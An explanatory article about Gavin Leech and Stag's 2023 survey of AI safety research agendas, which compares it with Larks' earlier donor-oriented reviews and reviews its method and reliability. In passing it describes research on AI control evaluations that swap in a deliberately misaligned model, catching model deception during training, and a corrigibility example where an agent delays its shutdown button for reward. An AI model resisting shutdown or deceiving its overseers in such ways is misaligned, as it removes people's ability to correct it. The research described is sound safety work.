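# The 2023 "Shallow Review of Live Agendas in Alignment and Safety"

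## What is the 2023 review, and how does it differ from Larks' reviews?

The 2023 review, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, indexes the technical research on AI safety under way in late 2023. Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the consultancy Arb Research, wrote it with a co-author who goes by Stag. They posted it on 27 November 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate about risks from advanced AI takes place. Leech's username there is technicalities.

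AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Technical AI safety is scientific and engineering work to keep AI from causing serious harm, including alignment but excluding policy and advocacy. A research agenda is a line of work with a shared aim or method, which may involve several teams or just one person. Leech and Stag counted an agenda as live if they had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it.

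Much of this research never appears in a journal. Many researchers post it on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for alignment work, or on the preprint server arXiv. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) reports that the number of alignment articles on those two platforms rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, too many for most researchers to read in full.

Leech started from the premise that people cannot allocate resources well without knowing where they go now. Existing overviews of the field were mostly too old to help. Worse, researchers had almost no common knowledge of what everyone was doing and why, or of which ideas had been dropped and which had only been renamed. "Debate", for example, was originally a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. *Appendices to the live agendas*, a companion post published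 the same day, lists it among seemingly dead ideas, with a note that it now goes by "Critiques" and "ERO" (externalised reasoning oversight, or getting a model to reason in text that people can check). A newcomer searching for the old name in 2023 could easily have concluded that the work had stopped.

The review is intended for someone with a specific question, such as what happened to an idea they heard about at a conference, who else is working on a topic, or roughly how many people are. Leech called the document unreadably long and meant people to search it rather than read it through. He also said that, unlike an earlier series, "the late Larks reviews", it was not primarily meant to direct donations.

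### Larks' reviews, 2016 to 2021

Larks, a pseudonymous writer, reviewed AI safety organisations once a year, usually in December, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers. The first review covered 2016. By then a few charities were working on AI risk, and Larks knew of nobody who had compared them. Larks likened the job to GiveWell's evaluations of global health charities and to a securities analyst's research on possible investments.

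Larks judged each organisation's output over the year against its budget to get a sense of its average cost-effectiveness. Larks then compared the organisation's financial reserves with its next budget to see how urgently it needed money.

The second part is arithmetic, but the first is much harder because AI safety has no unit of output. GiveWell can estimate life-years and an analyst can look at profits, but nobody can directly measure how far a paper reduces the risk from AI. Larks read the papers and judged how much each one added to existing knowledge and whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. In *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Alex Flint thought this was the right approach, and better than counting publications. But Flint pointed out that the conclusions depended on knowing what makes alignment research valuable, and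 doubted that anyone could say with confidence which work from 2012 or 2018 had advanced the field.

Larks deliberately focused on organisations, rather than following good researchers and funding them directly wherever they worked. Larks thought that funding institutions based on their track record kept them accountable. Larks accepted that this favoured older organisations, and advised in the 2018 review that new groups should get their money from people who know them closely.

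Larks posted the last review on 23 December 2021. It covers work from 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021 and has a listed reading time of 73 minutes on the forum. Each organisation gets a short introduction, a paragraph on each of its main papers and a note on its finances. Each paper has a topic tag so readers can search across organisations. Larks sent the draft sections to many of the organisations before publishing.

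For example, Larks summarised a dozen papers from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and argued with some of them. Andrew Critch had described futures in which competition between AI-run companies ends in human extinction. Larks could not see how competition would lead to that, since standard economics suggests that fierce competition between firms is good for their customers. Larks also warned that the survey understated CHAI's output because the group published too much to cover, whereas an organisation with one report a year would get full coverage.

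The finances came next. CHAI had spent $1.25 million in 2021, planned to spend about $1.75 million in 2022, and held around $11 million in cash and pledges. Larks divided the reserves by the coming year's budget:

$$\text{runway} = \frac{\text{cash and grants}}{\text{next year's budget}} \approx \frac{\$11\text{m}}{\$1.75\text{m}} \approx 6\ \text{years}$$

Larks was sceptical of charities that sought more money to build up much more than 18 months of runway. By that standard, CHAI did not urgently need more money, regardless of how good its papers were.

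Larks found that a growing share of the best work came from inside companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had little use for small donations. Many of the charities already had enough money, and others disclosed too little for an outsider to evaluate them. Larks donated that year to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grantees include individual safety researchers, and named the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as a probable second choice. Larks had many conflicts of interest by then and declined to call this a recommendation. Larks also encoded the passage in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places, so that readers would form their own view before decoding it.

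### Why the series stopped, and what came next

On 30 August 2022, Larks announced in *Larks's Quick takes* that the series was ending and invited someone else to take it over. The reviews took a lot of time, and Larks had accumulated conflicts of interest. Larks had also written them partly to stay involved in the community, and no longer needed them for that.

The most interesting reason was that large funders, chiefly Open Philanthropy and the charitable foundation set up by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had come to dominate the field. Larks thought this left small donors with three poor options. They could give to a large organisation that the big funders supported, but this would mostly replace money those funders would have given. They could give to a large organisation that the big funders had turned down, but they would probably be wrong to disagree. Or they could give to a small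 organisation that the big funders had never heard of, but Larks had probably never heard of it either.

This is a strong argument against advising small donors, but a weaker one against reviewing the field. Nuño Sempere replied that the reviews could now matter by changing the large funders' minds. One of the two funders in the argument soon disappeared, because FTX went bankrupt that November. On LessWrong, a reader replying to Larks in *Larks's shortform* had never cared about the donation advice. This reader used the reviews to catch up on missed research, and told beginners to pick a dozen interesting papers from each one. Another reader said they had informally committed to continuing the series, but Larks' list of posts shows no further review up to January 2025.

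A different kind of overview had already appeared that August. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland wrote *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* because they thought no good source explained who was doing what, and why. They spent about 75 hours on it, and Larsen wrote roughly 85% of the text, mostly while attending a summer training programme for new alignment researchers.

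The 2022 overview "(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why" lists Larks' reviews among its predecessors but has a different format. A summary table lists 24 approaches, with the problem each one tackles, its current method and the number of people working on it. The entries include whole companies, university labs and one project that about one person had worked on for a summer. The main text explains each approach and then gives at least one author's opinion of it.

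On CHAI, for example, Larsen and Lifland put the staff at about 20 and concentrated on the strategy of its leader, Stuart Russell. He proposed training an AI in a cooperative game in which the AI and a human both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The AI's uncertainty should make it defer to the human. Larsen objected that this leaves out the hard part, which is getting a deep learning system to try to maximise the human's reward at all. Larks' reviews also contained plenty of this kind of argument, but used it to inform a decision about money, whereas Larsen and Lifland aimed to understand the research.

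In the 15 months between the overview and Leech and Stag's review, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and several of the groups in the overview's table changed direction. For example, the 2022 table lists Redwood Research under interpretability (working out what a trained model is computing) and adversarial training. Leech and Stag put "Redwood interp?" in their list of apparently dead ideas and describe the group's newer work on testing whether safety measures would hold up against a deliberately misaligned model.

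### Larks and the 2023 review compared

| | Larks' reviews | 2023 review |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Organisation | Research agenda, plus a section for labs with mixed work |
| Main reader | Donor | Researcher or newcomer with something to look up |
| Verdicts | On papers, and on where to give | Mostly left to critics, through links |
| Money figures | Budget, reserves and runway | A rough total, to show scale |
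| Policy work | Included | Left out |

Because the 2023 review is organised by agenda rather than by organisation, CHAI has no entry of its own among the agendas. It is named, "among others", under "reward learning", the attempt to have AI systems learn what people want from their behaviour or feedback. Anthropic's work is spread over at least three agendas, and the company also has an entry in the section for labs that pursue many approaches at once. The review is little help to a reader who wants to know whether CHAI had a good year, but it is much more useful than Larks' reviews for finding out who works on reward learning.

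Organising the review by agenda also makes the money figures harder to use. Funders and charities keep accounts by organisation, so Leech often had to attach an organisation's total to a single agenda. The entry for reward learning gives CHAI's resources as $12,222,246 for 2021. That is almost ten times what Larks recorded CHAI as spending that year and fairly close to what Larks recorded as its reserves, so it is very unlikely to be an annual budget. Redwood's total of $5.3 million appears under two separate agendas. Leech labels these figures as covering the whole organisation and offers funding and staff numbers only as a rough way to tell a massive lab from a lone researcher. They are good enough for that, but they can't be added up to find the field's total spending or used to calculate a runway.

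Larks told readers which papers were excellent and which arguments failed, whereas Leech and Stag mostly link to other people's criticism. Their entries include a line for five tests of an organisation's trustworthiness, taken from the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, but every score is a question mark. Leech's stated reason is that people in the field often know little about each other. However, in a short editorial Leech suggests, with low confidence, that one popular branch of interpretability probably has enough people by now, which is useful information for donors.

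Leech offers some advice on donating, but it is essentially to let specialists decide. One of the funds he names is the Long-Term Future Fund, which Larks had donated to two years earlier.

The 2023 review is therefore a successor to Larks' reviews in a limited sense, though Leech and Stag did not claim to be continuing the series. After a gap of almost two years, it again provided what the LessWrong reader had valued, a broad survey of what research exists and who is doing it. But it did not evaluate charities, so a donor in December 2023 would not have found organisations' output weighed against their budgets.

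## How does the review divide the field, and what does it list for each agenda?

Leech and Stag sort the research by what people are trying to do. Three headings cover work aimed at understanding existing models, controlling them, and having AI do much of the alignment research itself. A fourth covers theory, and a fifth covers laboratories that do several of these things at once.

In a recount of the LessWrong text as it stood in May 2024, 55 entries had at least part of the standard template filled in. Of these, 11 are about understanding models, 14 about controlling them, 6 about making AI solve the problem, 18 about theory, and 6 about laboratories. The copy Leech posted on the Effective Altruism Forum also has 55, but it includes a one-person interpretability project that is no longer in the LessWrong version and lacks a later entry on editing a model's weights.

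### Understand existing models

Researchers who work on evaluations, or "evals", study how trained models behave, and many build tests for dangerous capabilities. Models can often do more than anyone realised at release, and developers must know what a model can do to decide what security they need. Leech concedes that researchers usually test only a few samples from a vast space of possible behaviour. He separates this work from evaluations meant to support regulation, which look for shocking cases that politicians will understand, and gives those a short note but no entry.

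Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings. In the ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability, they try to reconstruct every algorithm a network has learned, one circuit at a time. A circuit is a set of connected units that together perform some computation. If the reconstruction worked, someone could tell whether a model was planning to do harm, and then edit or delete it. Concept-based interpretability is a fallback in case reconstructing the circuits proves too hard. Its proponents skip the circuits and try to identify something high-level, such as the model's objectives.

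The last subdivision covers how a model came to learn what it did. Timaeus, a small research group, looks for phase transitions, the points in training when new structure forms in a network. The group reasons that by the end of training it may be too late to do anything about a deceptive model, so it is better to catch the deception as it develops.

### Control the thing

Here the aim is to affect a model's behaviour predictably. By far the largest entry is "prosaic alignment", which means adjusting a model by optimising its outputs. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Leech says this is more a part of other agendas than an agenda itself. He had to supply its assumptions himself, including that alignment is easier than the relevant capabilities and that a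 model will find it hard to deceive people without practice. In the Effective Altruism Forum copy, he adds that he had not seen any of the companies involved state this theory of change.

Redwood Research's control evaluations start from a more pessimistic assumption. Testers take a plan for deploying a model safely and secretly swap in a model they have deliberately made misaligned. They then simulate the deployment until a catastrophe happens, the safeguards confidently identify the bad model, or the scenario ends without either. This tests the people and procedures around the model, so it could be useful even if nobody knows how to align the model itself.

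The other subdivisions cover preventing deception, editing a model's internals, getting it to learn what people want, and keeping its goals stable in unfamiliar situations. In activation engineering, an example of editing, researchers change the numbers that pass through a network while it runs to steer what it produces. Mild optimisation, which comes under stable goals, means building an AI that settles for a good enough result, because pushing a slightly wrong goal to its maximum could be disastrous.

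### Make AI solve it

The main entry under this heading is Superalignment, a team that OpenAI set up in July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* gives the team's goal as building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which the company could then run on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI planned to develop a scalable training method, check the resulting model for problematic behaviour and internals, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its techniques caught them.

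Much of the rest is scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. Elicit, a company that grew out of the research group Ought, wants to supervise the steps of a system's reasoning as well as its final answer. This should give the system less reason to exploit flaws in its developers' measure of success. Cyborgism keeps a person in charge throughout and uses language models to speed up that person's research.

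Leech thinks the big labs are "betting the farm" on scalable oversight. He says the bet depends on no huge jumps in capability and no irreversible errors in what models learn to pursue. These conditions are hard to meet because an AI that does research has to be capable enough to help but weak enough for people to check its work.

### Theory

Leech describes theory as working out what the field needs to figure out and then doing that, and says it "used to be all we could do". The heading covers complete solutions to alignment (which he calls "galaxy-brained"), the nature of agency, and cooperation among AIs and people. It also covers corrigibility (how to get a superintelligent agent to keep listening to humans) and ontology identification (how such an agent represents the world and how to make it report what it knows).

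The theory group at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), for example, wants to train an AI so that people can extract what it knows even when it has an incentive to hide it. John Wentworth studies whether different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. If they do, people have less reason to worry about whether an advanced AI will know what they mean by "love".

Rubi Hudson works on performative prediction, where making a forecast changes the outcome. A forecast of a bank run can cause one, so a system rewarded only for accuracy might learn to push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. Manifund's *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI* describes Hudson's project to score two or more predictors against each other. Making the world more predictable helps every predictor, so none gains an advantage by doing it.

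Theory has almost a third of the entries, but its headcounts total only about 70 people, fewer than Leech estimates for ambitious mechanistic interpretability alone. Corrigibility has one entry, with three people. So a long list of entries under a heading mostly means that the work is split into many small projects.

### Laboratories with miscellaneous efforts

The fifth heading covers Google DeepMind's alignment team, Anthropic, Apollo Research, FAR, David Krueger's academic group and the AI Objectives Institute. These groups pursue many different approaches, which Leech admits is awkward in a list organised by topic. His entry for the DeepMind team points to six other kinds of work in the document. FAR's stated niche is research that is too large for academics but not quite in the interests of the big companies, such as exposing embarrassing flaws in their models.

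### The entry template

A full entry has nine lines:

- a one-sentence summary
- a theory of change, meaning the steps by which the research is supposed to reduce risk
- some names
- an estimate of full-time equivalents (FTEs), the amount of work done by one person working full time
- some outputs from 2023
- critiques
- funders
- five tests of trustworthiness
- resources

The names are only there to help readers get their bearings, and Leech told one commenter that they were not an honour.

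The five tests come from Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (November 2017), written in response to an AI researcher who asked what a good project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would look like. "Trustworthy command" means that the people with legal and practical control can be relied on, and an adequate level requires them to understand how dangerous the work is. "Closure" is the ability to keep discoveries secret, and "opsec" is security strong enough to stop attackers such as a foreign intelligence agency from stealing the code. "Common good" is a credible commitment to humanity's welfare, now and in the long run. "Alignment mindset" means that someone with real technical authority must be able to invent deep new safety measures, and everyone must expect the job to be extremely hard.

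Leech deliberately left the tests unscored. They make sense for OpenAI or Anthropic but fit a lone theorist with a small grant much less well, so even a reviewer willing to give scores would have had trouble filling in many of the lines. Yudkowsky also had a sixth test, whether a project has enough resources to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious rivals. The template has a separate line for resources, but it records only money.

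### One entry in full: the Open Agency Architecture

The Open Agency Architecture is a plan by David "davidad" Dalrymple. In Leech's summary, AI helps build a detailed world simulation that humans understand, and people state their preferences about the future. The system makes its plans inside that simulation, and formal verification establishes that it will respect at least the coarse preferences.

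The world model is not a single forecast. davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, proposes a set of probability distributions, to allow for the things nobody can put a precise probability on. Roughly, a policy $\pi$ is acceptable only if it is very likely to be safe under every distribution $P$ in the set $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} P(\text{safe} \mid \pi) \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

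Here $\varepsilon$ is the risk people are willing to tolerate. The set must be wide enough to include something close to reality, but if it is too wide, no useful policy will pass.

Under theory of change, Leech writes that researchers would need to specify the concepts in the simulation, describe physical situations mathematically to an "unprecedented" degree, and verify long sequences of states and actions. They would not need to solve ARC's problem of getting a trained model to reveal hidden knowledge. davidad also argues that if one of the plan's main hypotheses is false, people would find out before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe.

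The entry also names davidad, Evan Miyazono and Daniel Windham, and gives the headcount as "5?". Under outputs, Leech says that several teams are working out the details. The critique is a comment by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, who was mainly summarising the plan. He did remark that finding a suitable policy is essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI, which is a serious objection if it is right. The listed funders are a future backer of Atlas Computing, the estate of the technologist Peter Eckersley, and "the might of the post-Cummings British state". The five tests are marked with a question mark.

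The review lists resources of "very roughly £50,000,000", or £10 million for each of the five people. Leech was probably looking ahead to a public research programme. *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), announces £59 million over four years for a programme under davidad, to fund researchers and engineers at many institutions. The money would therefore mostly pay for people who had not yet started and so were not in the 2023 headcount.

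### People and money

The entries vary enormously in size. The question marks below are Leech's own.

| Agenda or laboratory | FTEs | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| Prosaic alignment | about 1,000 | "some large fraction of the AI industry" |
| Ambitious mechanistic interpretability | 80? | "many millions" |
| Anthropic | 60? | about $100 million |
| OpenAI's Superalignment | 30? | about $100 million of compute |
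| Open Agency Architecture | 5? | very roughly £50 million |
| Performative prediction | 1 | $33,200 |

The headcounts add up to about 1,500, but two-thirds of that comes from one rough guess for prosaic alignment, which includes people at companies such as OpenAI and Scale who train commercial models to behave well. Without that entry, the total is about 500. By comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had about 300 FTEs in 2022 and about 600 in 2025.

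The figure of 500 looks plausible, but this is partly luck. It counts some people more than once. Chris Olah appears under both mechanistic interpretability and Anthropic, and Neel Nanda under both mechanistic interpretability and DeepMind. Activation engineering has two entries, one as interpretability and one as model editing, with about 15 and 20 people respectively, and both list the same outputs. But 15 of the 55 entries have no headcount. The review doesn't give enough information to tell how far these errors cancel out.

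The money is worse. Only 25 entries give a sum, another 8 have a phrase such as "large", and 22 have nothing. The sums also measure different things:

- **Computing power.** OpenAI promised Superalignment 20% of the compute it had secured so far, spread over four years. If that was worth $100 million, it comes to $25 million a year. Half a dozen sources later told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it.
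- **A short grant.** The $33,200 for performative prediction was four months of Hudson's salary, according to Manifund. Over a full year, that rate would be about $100,000.
- **A whole organisation's money.** The $5.3 million that Leech gives twice for Redwood, under control evaluations and mechanistic anomaly detection, exactly matches a general-support grant that Open Philanthropy recommended. It may therefore be one donation, not a year's spending.
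- **Income.** FAR's $1.5 million is its income for 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk's £3.4 million is also a year's income, in a different currency.

For the same reasons, dividing an entry's money by its headcount to get a cost per researcher would usually produce nonsense.

### The graveyard

Leech and Stag later moved "Graveyard", their list of seemingly dead ideas, from *Appendices to the live agendas* into the main post. Eleven of its 17 items have a note on where the idea or the work has gone, so the list is at least as useful for tracing changes of name as for finding out what failed.

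Debate had taken on other names, but the old name was still sometimes used. The 2023 papers that Leech lists under Anthropic and New York University include *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and the LessWrong text describes that entry as "debate 2.0". Oracle AI is a system that only answers questions, and tool AI is a system that people use as an instrument. Leech and Stag think large language models absorbed both ideas, so hardly anyone needs a separate agenda for them.

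Some of the notes give little information. The note on limiting an AI's side effects points to "power aversion", but *Appendices to the live agendas* elsewhere lists the state of research on power aversion as "unknown". There is no note for quantilizers, which are systems that pick at random from the best few per cent of options instead of always taking the top one. The live entry on mild optimisation has much the same purpose, so the idea behind quantilizers may have survived too.

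The review listed iterated amplification in the graveyard, but only under the abbreviation "IDA", with an arrow to critiques and recursive reward modelling. In this proposal, a person works on hard questions with the help of AI assistants, and developers train a new model to imitate what the whole team produces. The new model then becomes the assistant for the next round. One reader didn't see the entry and was surprised that the proposal seemed to be missing. Leech explained that people no longer used the name much and agreed to spell it out. The reader objected that recursive reward modelling is a different proposal, because it keeps a human involved in judging the AI's work, while iterated amplification can in principle continue without one.

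## How was the review made, and how far can it be trusted?

Leech included only agendas he had heard of. He expected the list to be a couple of months behind because he doesn't go to parties, where he might hear about newer work. Where possible, he and Stag wrote the entries from public documents or private correspondence. For example, FOCAL, a group that applies game theory to AI, submitted the criticism that its own theory of change was "not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI".

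Leech thanks 26 people by name for their comments. At least 11 of them, including Neel Nanda, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo and Adam Gleave of FAR, are listed in the review as working on agendas it covers. They were well placed to catch mistakes about their own work, but they also had an interest in how it was described. Leech does not say which entries each person checked.

Nobody had read all of the material, himself and Stag included, and he thought the post probably still contained more than ten inaccurate claims. He doesn't say how long was spent on each entry. The follow-up, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), reports about an hour per entry, but it used only public information, so the figure may not hold for 2023.

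### What Leech left out

Leech originally wanted to cover only alignment. People pointed out that this would exclude most of the work, because evaluations and the less ambitious kinds of interpretability contribute to safety without being alignment research. So he widened the review to all technical safety.

He still left out governance and advocacy, reasoning that such work naturally attracts attention. He regretted that this also excluded some technical work on policy, such as safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy) and monitoring of who uses large amounts of computing power.

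He could not include secret research. He also did not look for work by ordinary laboratories and academics who don't describe it as alignment, although he acknowledged there was a notable amount of it. This second exclusion matters most to anyone using the review to find gaps in the field, since a topic may be missing because nobody works on it or because the people who do have never posted on LessWrong.

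### Conflicts of interest

Leech wrote the review without funding. He often works with two groups that appear in it. Alignment of Complex Systems has two entries, and PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, gets a friendly mention in his editorial. He had also worked with the team behind shard theory, which models an agent as a collection of competing influences.

The two copies of the review contain different funding disclosures. In the LessWrong copy, Leech discloses that Lightspeed Grants, a funding programme, had given Arb an open-ended grant. In the Effective Altruism Forum copy, he instead discloses that he had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for money for the review. The Forum copy is probably the earlier version, since it also lacks several later corrections. Both copies encourage readers to donate to both funders, but each discloses a connection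 to only one of them.

There is little sign that these ties distorted the entries. Leech gives no scores, so he could not have scored a friend's project too highly. He did choose which criticisms to link to, but the shard theory entry links to five, more than most entries do. The ties could have influenced which projects he had heard of, which would be much harder to detect.

### What readers corrected

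Many commenters had worked on the research they discussed, so their comments are a useful test of the review's accuracy. The table shows the main factual corrections and whether the archived LessWrong text includes them.

| Subject | Reader's correction | LessWrong text |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount of the learning-theoretic agenda | About 2 full-time staff, not 3–6 | Fixed |
| Headcount of causal foundations | Probably 4–8 | Fixed |
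| A $68,000 grant to one researcher | The researcher had received nothing | Removed |
| Reverse engineering of models by hand | Still active | Fixed |
| Funder of a project on optimising flawed measures | The Long-Term Future Fund, not the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Fixed |
| Name of Anthropic's Zac Hatfield-Dodds | Not "Hatfield-Dobbs" | Fixed |
| Critique of the Open Agency Architecture | Mainly a summary | Not fixed |

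The headcounts were difficult partly because it is unclear who counts. The learning-theoretic agenda is Vanessa Kosoy's attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for one to be aligned. A member of the project counted another major contributor besides the two full-time staff. The headcount for causal foundations, which uses causal models to study what incentives an AI agent has, depended on how to add up small and medium amounts of time from various PhD students. For small groups like these, an error of a factor of two seems normal. None of the corrections concerned the two largest estimates, for prosaic alignment and ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which affect the total far more.

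The disputed grant was for a one-person interpretability project. The researcher had applied to Lightspeed and been rejected. Stag had found the sum in a list of recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a related funder. One explanation in the comments was that Lightspeed used this fund's software, and the fund had posted the results too early. About a week later, Lightspeed told the researcher to expect a grant after all, because the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn had increased his giving through the programme. Lightspeed had not yet received the money, however, and warned that the amount could change. The review had therefore treated a recommendation as a payment, and could have done the same in other entries that took their sums from such lists.

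Leech had also written that it was unclear whether people were still doing much reverse engineering (working out by hand how parts of a model function). A researcher who had trained under Nanda replied that three of the four outputs from Nanda's recent trainees were reverse engineering. Leech agreed at once, and the text now describes this work as "alive and well", citing three papers. The original statement was a serious mistake, because the review's main purpose is to tell people what is still going on.

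The mistake left uncorrected is that the review lists Nate Soares' comment on davidad's plan as a critique. A reader pointed out that Soares had said he was only trying to restate the idea, so the comment doesn't offer a considered case against the plan. The review also lists a post by Dearnaley as a critique of mild optimisation, but Dearnaley explained that the main argument was broader, namely that an AI that handles uncertainty badly enough to need mild optimisation would also be bad at science, and so less dangerous. The "critiques" line is best read as a list of related discussion.

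Readers also found omissions, and one comment led Leech to add a missing agenda, now called AI control. He didn't act on every suggestion. A reader named a group at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that was working on mild optimisation, but the mild optimisation entry still lists no people.

Leech made fewer corrections to the Forum copy, so the LessWrong version is the better one to use. In August 2026, the Forum copy still had the misspelt name. It also lists the disputed grant, at $86,000.

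The corrections suggest that the review is much more reliable on which agendas exist and who works on them than on their size, funding or current health. They also suggest that Leech's estimate of more than ten errors was realistic, since readers found most of that number just by checking topics they knew well. Nobody checked every entry, so an entry may lack corrections only because no knowledgeable reader looked at it.

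### Did the review use the field's terms correctly?

One reader objected to two of the headings. Leech uses "scalable oversight" broadly, and says it is hard to separate cleanly from ambitious mechanistic interpretability. The reader replied that people in the industry use the term for the narrower problem of providing a good training signal for a model that is already very capable, which is different from examining the model's internals. On this view, scalable oversight belongs under "Control the thing", with the other ways of shaping a model's behaviour, rather than under "Make AI solve it".

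The second objection was to "prosaic alignment", which Leech used as the name for a kind of technique. The reader pointed out that Paul Christiano had coined the term for the alignment of prosaic AI, meaning AI built with roughly today's methods. The alignment technique itself can be exotic. By that definition, most of the work under the review's first three headings is prosaic alignment, including mechanistic interpretability.

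The reader was right about the history, and the difference matters to anyone who compares the review with older writing. Leech had already said that he preferred the name "blind output alignment" but that "prosaic alignment" was well established. He kept both headings in 2023. The team changed the name to "iterative alignment" in the 2024 edition, but for a different reason from the reader's. They thought a category should generally have a name that the people in it would accept.

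Some work was also hard to categorize. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked where to put a project that combines a type of world model with a planning method that aims for good enough results. Leech suggested three places, depending on the project's ambition, and eventually chose "galaxy-brained end-to-end solutions". The review generally lists each piece of work under one heading, so a reader who checks only one can easily miss something relevant.

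Another reader proposed a grid instead. One side would have five levels of system, from a single AI up to a whole society of humans and AIs. The other would have four stages: design, training, deployment and long-run evolution. Unlike Leech's list, the grid would show where nobody was working, because those cells would be empty. But it would be worse for looking up a half-remembered idea, which is what Leech wanted people to use the review for.

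### Did the scope favour work known on LessWrong?

A commenter accused Leech of reinforcing a bubble by choosing projects familiar to the LessWrong crowd. The example was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a US National Science Foundation (NSF) grant programme that had already given 16 academic teams at American universities between $250,000 and $800,000 each for their projects. The total was therefore between $4 million and $12.8 million. The upper end exceeds Leech's guess of $10 million for the resources of DeepMind's alignment team.

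After a quick look, Leech thought only one of the grantees, Sharon Li, was doing anything relevant to AGI, and he invited the commenter to correct him. He also rejected the wider complaint that he had ignored work on institutions and society. The document was already unmanageable without that work, and he said leaving it out did not mean he was indifferent to it.

The commenter replied that the sharp distinction between making today's systems safe and making AGI safe is controversial, and that most of the NSF abstracts looked potentially relevant. The commenter also argued that Open Philanthropy was a partner in the programme and its staff helped evaluate the projects, so they were unlikely to have chosen many irrelevant ones.

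The second reply is reasonable evidence but not conclusive, because a funder can have broader aims than Leech's review. The first is closer to the real disagreement. Research on reliable machine learning will seem directly useful to someone who expects AGI to fail in roughly the ways current systems do, but much less useful to someone who expects new kinds of failure, such as deliberate deception. Leech applied the second view without arguing for it, on the basis of a quick look.

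Another commenter predicted that most of the work that eventually matters would come from fields such as control theory, and that alignment researchers would recognise the connection only later. If so, a survey that relies on how researchers describe their own work could not identify that work before then.

Leech's team later partly accepted this criticism. For the 2024 edition, they searched conferences and arXiv for work that does not appear on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and they added an entry for the NSF programme. The 2023 review is best understood as a survey of the community that calls its work AI safety or alignment, and of some neighbouring communities.

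### Would a wiki or deeper reviews be better?

Several readers wanted a different kind of document. One suggested a community wiki where researchers could describe their own work and keep the descriptions current, but acknowledged that somebody would have to decide which projects are legitimate enough to include. Such a wiki would have prevented most of the errors in the table. Another reader proposed a shared document whose maintainers would accept nearly all of researchers' edits about their own topics and check other edits more closely.

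Letting people write their own entries is also a problem, because once funders and newcomers rely on a list, the people on it have a reason to make themselves look good. One commenter called the review a rare moment of clarity for this reason, and expected later updates to face that pressure.

Other readers wanted more judgement. One described a survey that would pick a single view of the alignment problem and use it to explain every agenda and the assumptions each depends on. The commenter thought the field had plenty of views but lacked convergence, and that people often could not tell what they disagreed about. Leech's format gives limited help with this, because a theory of change shows why researchers like their own plan, but not which of its assumptions a critic would reject.

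Writing opinionated responses to other people's agendas is difficult because it takes so much time. A researcher who had written three estimated that each took about 100 hours, just to state clearly why they disagreed.

The review's pointer to "Holtman's neglected result", under corrigibility, shows why this takes so long. Leech gives no explanation of the result. One reader spent an hour or two on Holtman's paper and described its main example in the comments. An agent earns 10 points for each turn of normal work until a human presses its shutdown button, which is due to happen in six turns. It can instead take a turn worth 8 points that pushes the press back by 0.6 of a turn. Left to itself, the agent delays 12 times and gets 14 turns of reward instead of six. The remedy is to pay it a bonus when the press happens:

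$$\text{bonus} = V_{\text{never pressed}} - V_{\text{pressed}}$$

Here $V$ is the total future reward the agent can expect in each case. The bonus makes up for everything the agent loses by shutting down, so the agent no longer gains from delaying the press or bringing it forward.

The reader recognised this as an existing solution whose known flaw is that the agent has no reason to keep the button working. The reader argued that Holtman's modified design overcorrected and gave the agent a reason to press the button itself. Holtman replied that the modification was meant to protect the equipment the agent needs to carry out a shutdown, and that the paper's simulation and proof both rule out an incentive to press the button. Their exchange, about one passing reference in a list of 55 entries, did not settle whether the design works.

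Another commenter replied to the calls for more depth that deep and shallow reviews serve very different purposes, and that one should not stop anyone from writing the other. Careful critiques of all 55 entries, at 100 hours each, would take 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work, and many of the agendas would probably change before the last critique was finished.

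## How was the review received, and how has its map lasted?

By April 2025, the review had 332 points and 69 comments on LessWrong, ranking 22nd by score among the site's 2023 posts. The site's editors also curated it, which means they recommended it to all readers. LessWrong's Oliver Habryka wrote in the curation notice that "posts like this should come out every few months". Leech (2024) quoted the notice when he applied for money to update the review.

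LessWrong users later voted on which posts from 2023 had held up best. The review came 46th of 214, though it is listed as number 45 because LessWrong numbers the results from zero. The site gives a prominent place to about the top fifty, so the review only just qualified. Posts that went deeply into a single agenda often did better. Redwood's work on AI control came first, a critical analysis of Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda, which concerns shared concepts, came 14th, and an explanation of davidad's plan came 24th, though Vanessa Kosoy's status report on the learning-theoretic agenda finished one place below the review.

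### Who used it?

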